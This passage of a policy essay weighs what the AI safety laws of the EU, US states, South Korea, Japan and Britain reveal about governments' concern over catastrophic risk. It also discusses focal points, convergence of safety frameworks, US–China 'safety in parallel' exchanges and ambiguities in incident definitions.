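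Nagrath's article for a Washington think tank sets out the American complaint in full. The EU bases its maximum fines on worldwide revenue, so a company could lose money it earned in unrelated businesses. Microsoft, for example, took in $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was earning about $13 billion a year. Chinese companies have few European customers, and Nagrath argues that they can therefore spend on research what their American rivals spend on compliance.

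The act limits fines for providers of general-purpose models to 3 percent of revenue, not the 7 percent Nagrath mentions, which is the act's top rate. For Microsoft, the maximum would be about $8.5 billion instead of $19.7 billion. The lower figure is still two-thirds of what its AI business earned, so the complaint about fines has some merit. The point about China is weaker, because Chinese companies avoid the cost only because they sell so little in Europe, and they would have the same duties if they sold more. American companies could also avoid it by leaving Europe, but they evidently think the market is worth more than the rules cost.

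In the separation condition, foreign developers reduce *C*, the cost to the government that makes the rule, and may also increase the side benefit, *m*. According to King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines*, a European Commission report on AI in the public sector treats reliance on non-European AI as a threat to democratic governance. An official who agreed might welcome any rule that burdened American companies.

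The same official ought to be reluctant to burden Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best hope of independence from American AI. Compliance has fixed costs, which are harder for Mistral to bear than for Google, yet the systemic-risk duties apply to both on the same terms. If European leaders want that independence, risking their leading developer is a real sacrifice, but a much smaller one than the United States would make by passing the same rule.

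### Late models and American retaliation

Europeans can reply that a strict law exposes them to other losses. Developers might withhold their best models, which would slow AI adoption by European businesses, and the US government might retaliate.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines the first of these. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Eleven percent of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7 percent. The study tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any of them.

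The losses look modest. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached European users of its web app 71 days late while it was the highest-rated model available, although European developers got it at the same time as American ones. If every affected release had come 71 days late, the average delay across all 375 releases would have been about eight days in the EU and five in Britain. These averages understate the harm from models that were never released there. Britain has similar data protection law and no AI act, so only the roughly three-day difference could be due to anything specific to the EU. GovAI attributes that difference mostly to how European regulators handled data protection.

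The EU AI Act could still cause delays that the data don't show, because the data end before the Commission could enforce the systemic-risk duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers that began in August, and developers may be more cautious when a regulator can examine their models. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) also expects any effect of the act to show in the coming years. Leaving the market might not free a company from the act, though. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the act may cover some models that developers never release publicly.

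The US government caused the most serious recent losses of access. After its export control directive of June 2026, Anthropic shut off all access to the two models concerned because it couldn't reliably exclude foreign nationals, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts the French president's warning that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months later than the company's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

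Europe could have suffered these losses without the EU AI Act, so they shouldn't be attributed to it. But they show why early access matters. An agency that defends hospitals and power grids wants to try a powerful hacking tool before criminals have something similar. As that access becomes more valuable, a European rule that puts it at risk becomes better evidence of concern.

American retaliation is also real, but most of it targets measures other than AI safety laws. The US trade office's annual list of foreign trade barriers, published in March (USTR, 2026), includes the EU AI Act, according to *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”* (St. Louis, 2026), a critical account by a consumer advocate. But when American lawmakers asked for a trade investigation in July, they named the EU's laws on digital markets and online content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into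 EU tech rules*). Three days later, Trump announced an investigation of fines on technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). He has also threatened a 100 percent tariff on EU countries that plan to tax digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

Washington's tariff proposals of 25 November give a better idea of how much the AI rules add. *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (冯, 2026) reports a proposed rate of 15 percent for the EU, which Washington justified by saying that the EU subsidises excess production. That rate is the ceiling the two sides had agreed in July 2025. Japan, whose AI law has no penalties, also faces a rate of up to 15 percent. The EU would probably have faced much the same proposal without its AI Act.

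The signal depends on the extra chance of retaliation that the rule brings. Suppose the systemic-risk duties cost the EU 2 in burdens on Mistral and delayed models, the side benefit is 3, foreign approval is worth nothing, and a concerned government values the added safety at 6. Concerned and unconcerned governments would both pass the duties, because they cost less than the side benefit. If the duties also added a 20 percent chance of retaliation costing 20, the total cost would rise to 6 and only a concerned government would pass them. If they added only a 2 percent chance, the total would be 2.4 and both would pass them. The evidence so far is closer to 2 percent, so the European duties are weaker evidence of willingness to pay than their strictness suggests, though their content is still evidence of belief.

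### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes the act as combining industrial promotion with basic duties on safety, transparency and user protection. The guide tells American companies to check that they comply before launching a product. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is too small to matter to a frontier developer. South Korea has model developers of its own, so a serious burden would have been better evidence of sincere concern there than in most countries, but the act doesn't impose one.

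South Korea and Japan have annoyed the United States more by helping their own industries than by regulating AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*, the American trade report's newer complaint about South Korea is that a ministry let only Korean companies bid to supply certain AI chips and cloud services, which has nothing to do with safety. According to St. Louis, the American complaint about Japan is about subsidies for domestic AI.

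Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes AI research and use. It asks companies to cooperate with the government and sets no fines. A government could have passed this law whether or not it feared catastrophe, so the law should barely change an observer's estimate of how likely it is that Japan's government is sincerely concerned about catastrophic risk.

Britain's government promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, then repeatedly put off the bill. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) gives reasons for delay that even a worried government might accept. Strict British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without reducing the worldwide risk much, and other countries are more likely to copy the rules of the larger EU market. The Trump administration might also treat foreign rules on American models as overreach. In the notation used earlier, a British law would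 have a small *s* however worried ministers were, so the delay is weak evidence of indifference.

In countries with few frontier developers, an observer can learn more from what the government itself funds than from its rules. Britain's AI Security Institute needs public money and scarce experts who could work elsewhere. A government that didn't believe AI could have dangerous capabilities would have little reason to keep paying people to test for them, although it might value the prestige or early access to new models.

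### What a law can do without proving anything

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described an experiment in which people had to meet someone in New York without being able to communicate or having agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central station, and almost everyone chose noon. The booth was no better than many other places, but people chose it because they expected the other person to. A solution that each side chooses for this reason is called a focal point.

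Suppose two governments want to warn each other about dangerous models and must decide which models count. Five thresholds look reasonable. If each government picks one at random, they have a 20 percent chance of picking the same one. If each has an 80 percent chance of picking a figure that several laws already use, and a 5 percent chance of picking each of the others, the probability of a match rises to 65 percent. Real governments can talk, so they don't have to guess. But every threshold suits some companies better than others, and a familiar figure makes it easier for negotiators to settle on one.

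The threshold of 10^26 operations has outlasted the rule it came from, President Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump revoked the order, so it is poor evidence of what the US government believes today, but the three state frontier laws and the decree that implements South Korea's act adopted its threshold.

Reporting forms can help in the same way. Before the United States and China can use the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on, their officials have to settle what counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and what the report should say. The state frontier laws and the EU's Code already contain rules on these points. If both countries' developers had to record the model involved, what it did, which safeguards failed and whether it was still running, officials could pass on the useful parts within hours. Without a common form, officials might spend the first day of an emergency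 working out what the other side's report meant.

Incident reporting is also among the areas of AI policy that gain most from international rules. A paper from the Institute for Law & AI compares nine such areas on criteria such as whether harm crosses borders and whether companies could move to escape a rule. It finds strong benefits from common rules on model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management, and lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, chip distribution and bias.

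Countries with few developers can supply much of this material. In November the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping the American midterms had weakened Trump's opposition, according to Uuk. It is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. It can offer definitions and reporting deadlines that several leading companies have already agreed to follow. Negotiators can use these without deciding whether European lawmakers were sincere.

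A focal point helps only governments that want to agree. A government unconcerned about catastrophic risk could easily accept the 10^26 threshold and keep racing.

### How far the rules have converged

CSIS compared nine texts: six American state bills, the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Most also call for protecting models from theft.

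These nine pieces of evidence aren't independent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's SB 1047 and then led the group that drafted the European Code's measures for reducing risk. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both a report for California's governor and part of the Code. The same few companies commented on most of the texts, and some campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic.

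Copying does, however, help a phrase become a focal point. People can meet at Grand Central even if they all got the idea from the same source. Similarly, a phrase that twenty legislatures copied from one draft is easier to agree on than twenty different phrases written separately, even though it is weaker evidence of what the legislatures believe.

None of the nine texts is Chinese, so they can't show whether the pattern extends to China, whose agreement would matter most. Some evidence suggests that it does. The Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 closely resembles the Seoul commitments. According to AI Frontiers, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, an evaluation program that Britain's institute built, for its 2025 frontier-risk tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the laboratory's work was moving closer to British and American practice in both the risks it studied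 and its methods.

Choosing Inspect is very weak evidence of Chinese concern, because the software is free and saves work. Using the same software is more useful for checking results. If a laboratory in Shanghai published the questions, settings and scoring method for a test, researchers in London could run the same test on the same model, provided they had access to it. However, Inspect can run trivial tests as well as serious ones.

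### Safety in parallel

Sheehan's July 2026 proposal for "AI safety in parallel" would let the United States and China use this common ground without agreeing to slow down. Officials would share methods for detecting dangerous capabilities and warnings about new threats. Non-governmental experts would do the same on less sensitive subjects. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that the approach may be too modest.

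Such exchanges build confidence in the other side's understanding, but not in its intentions. In the earlier example of a race, learning that B had good tests would not persuade A that B would hold back, but A might stop assuming that B was unaware of the risks, and so feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. B's tests could also protect A. Even a government that cares only about winning has reason to find out whether a new model will attack its own power grid.

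Understanding the risk better is most likely to persuade governments to take precautions that require little sacrifice. A selfish government might gladly adopt a test that takes a week and prevents an accident at home. However well it understood the risk, it might still refuse a test that delays its best model by six months, especially if foreigners would bear much of the harm.

Sharing tests is also risky, because learning how to detect a dangerous ability can teach someone how to build it. Sheehan would share a technique that made a rival's model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. But nobody can measure those percentages in advance, and suspicious officials would probably assume that the safety gain is small and the capability gain is large. When the technical details are too sensitive to share, Sheehan suggests discussing general approaches to testing. Trade restrictions make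 even those discussions harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's AI safety association, on a list that bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Ordinary conversation is still legal, but researchers can't always tell when a conversation becomes a prohibited transfer of technology.

Sheehan also advises Washington to refuse if China offers safety work only in exchange for more chips. A government that tests models to please another country may test them badly. Its tests would also be almost no evidence of concern, since an unconcerned government would want the chips just as much.

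Inexpensive laws make it easier for officials from different countries to talk to each other about their work. An official who has spent a year reading safety frameworks can describe what companies leave out of them, and one who has registered hundreds of chatbots can explain how to organise the work. Neither can learn much from an official whose country has no rules and nobody to administer them.

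### False assurance

Inexpensive rules may make people feel safer than they are. Newsom raised this worry about SB 1047, and it applies even more to the milder laws that followed. CSIS cites two 2025 reviews of leading companies that found weaknesses a foreign ministry would miss by counting published frameworks. In one, only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological terrorism or large cyberattacks. In the other, the best company scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management.

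However, the second review graded companies on their published frameworks. A disclosure rule makes weak safety plans easier to find if someone competent reads them. The rule mainly misleads people who treat the existence of a plan as proof that it is good.

A more lasting danger is that a focal point can be set too low. CSIS suggests that the final, mild version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which New York's law and a Massachusetts bill moved quickly towards it. Each legislature could then tell its critics that it had done what others did. If China and the United States later settled on the same minimum, they might find it harder to ask for more. A legislature can still go beyond the common text, as Illinois did by adding compulsory audits. Negotiators could reduce the risk by agreeing on definitions and forms first and the level of safety later.

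### The same words with different meanings

Governments can also agree on a phrase but understand it differently. A second paper from the Institute for Law & AI gives an example from 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised in a treaty not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before fully circling the Earth. On a strict reading, these were never in orbit, so the treaty didn't forbid them. They could approach the United States from directions that its early-warning radar didn't cover. The United States extended its warning systems, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named such missiles.

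AI rules have many similar gaps. A developer could stay just below 10^26 operations and still build a dangerous model, and "loss of control" can describe either an escaped model or a phone assistant that buys the wrong ticket. The Hugging Face hack was reportable in Europe but apparently not in California.

Real cases are a better test than a glossary of whether two countries understand terms the same way. Before the United States and China rely on their incident channel, each could take the same ten past incidents and write down which ones it would report, how soon and why. They could then fix the definitions behind any disagreements. The incidents should already be public, because a government might otherwise refuse to take part simply to protect secrets.
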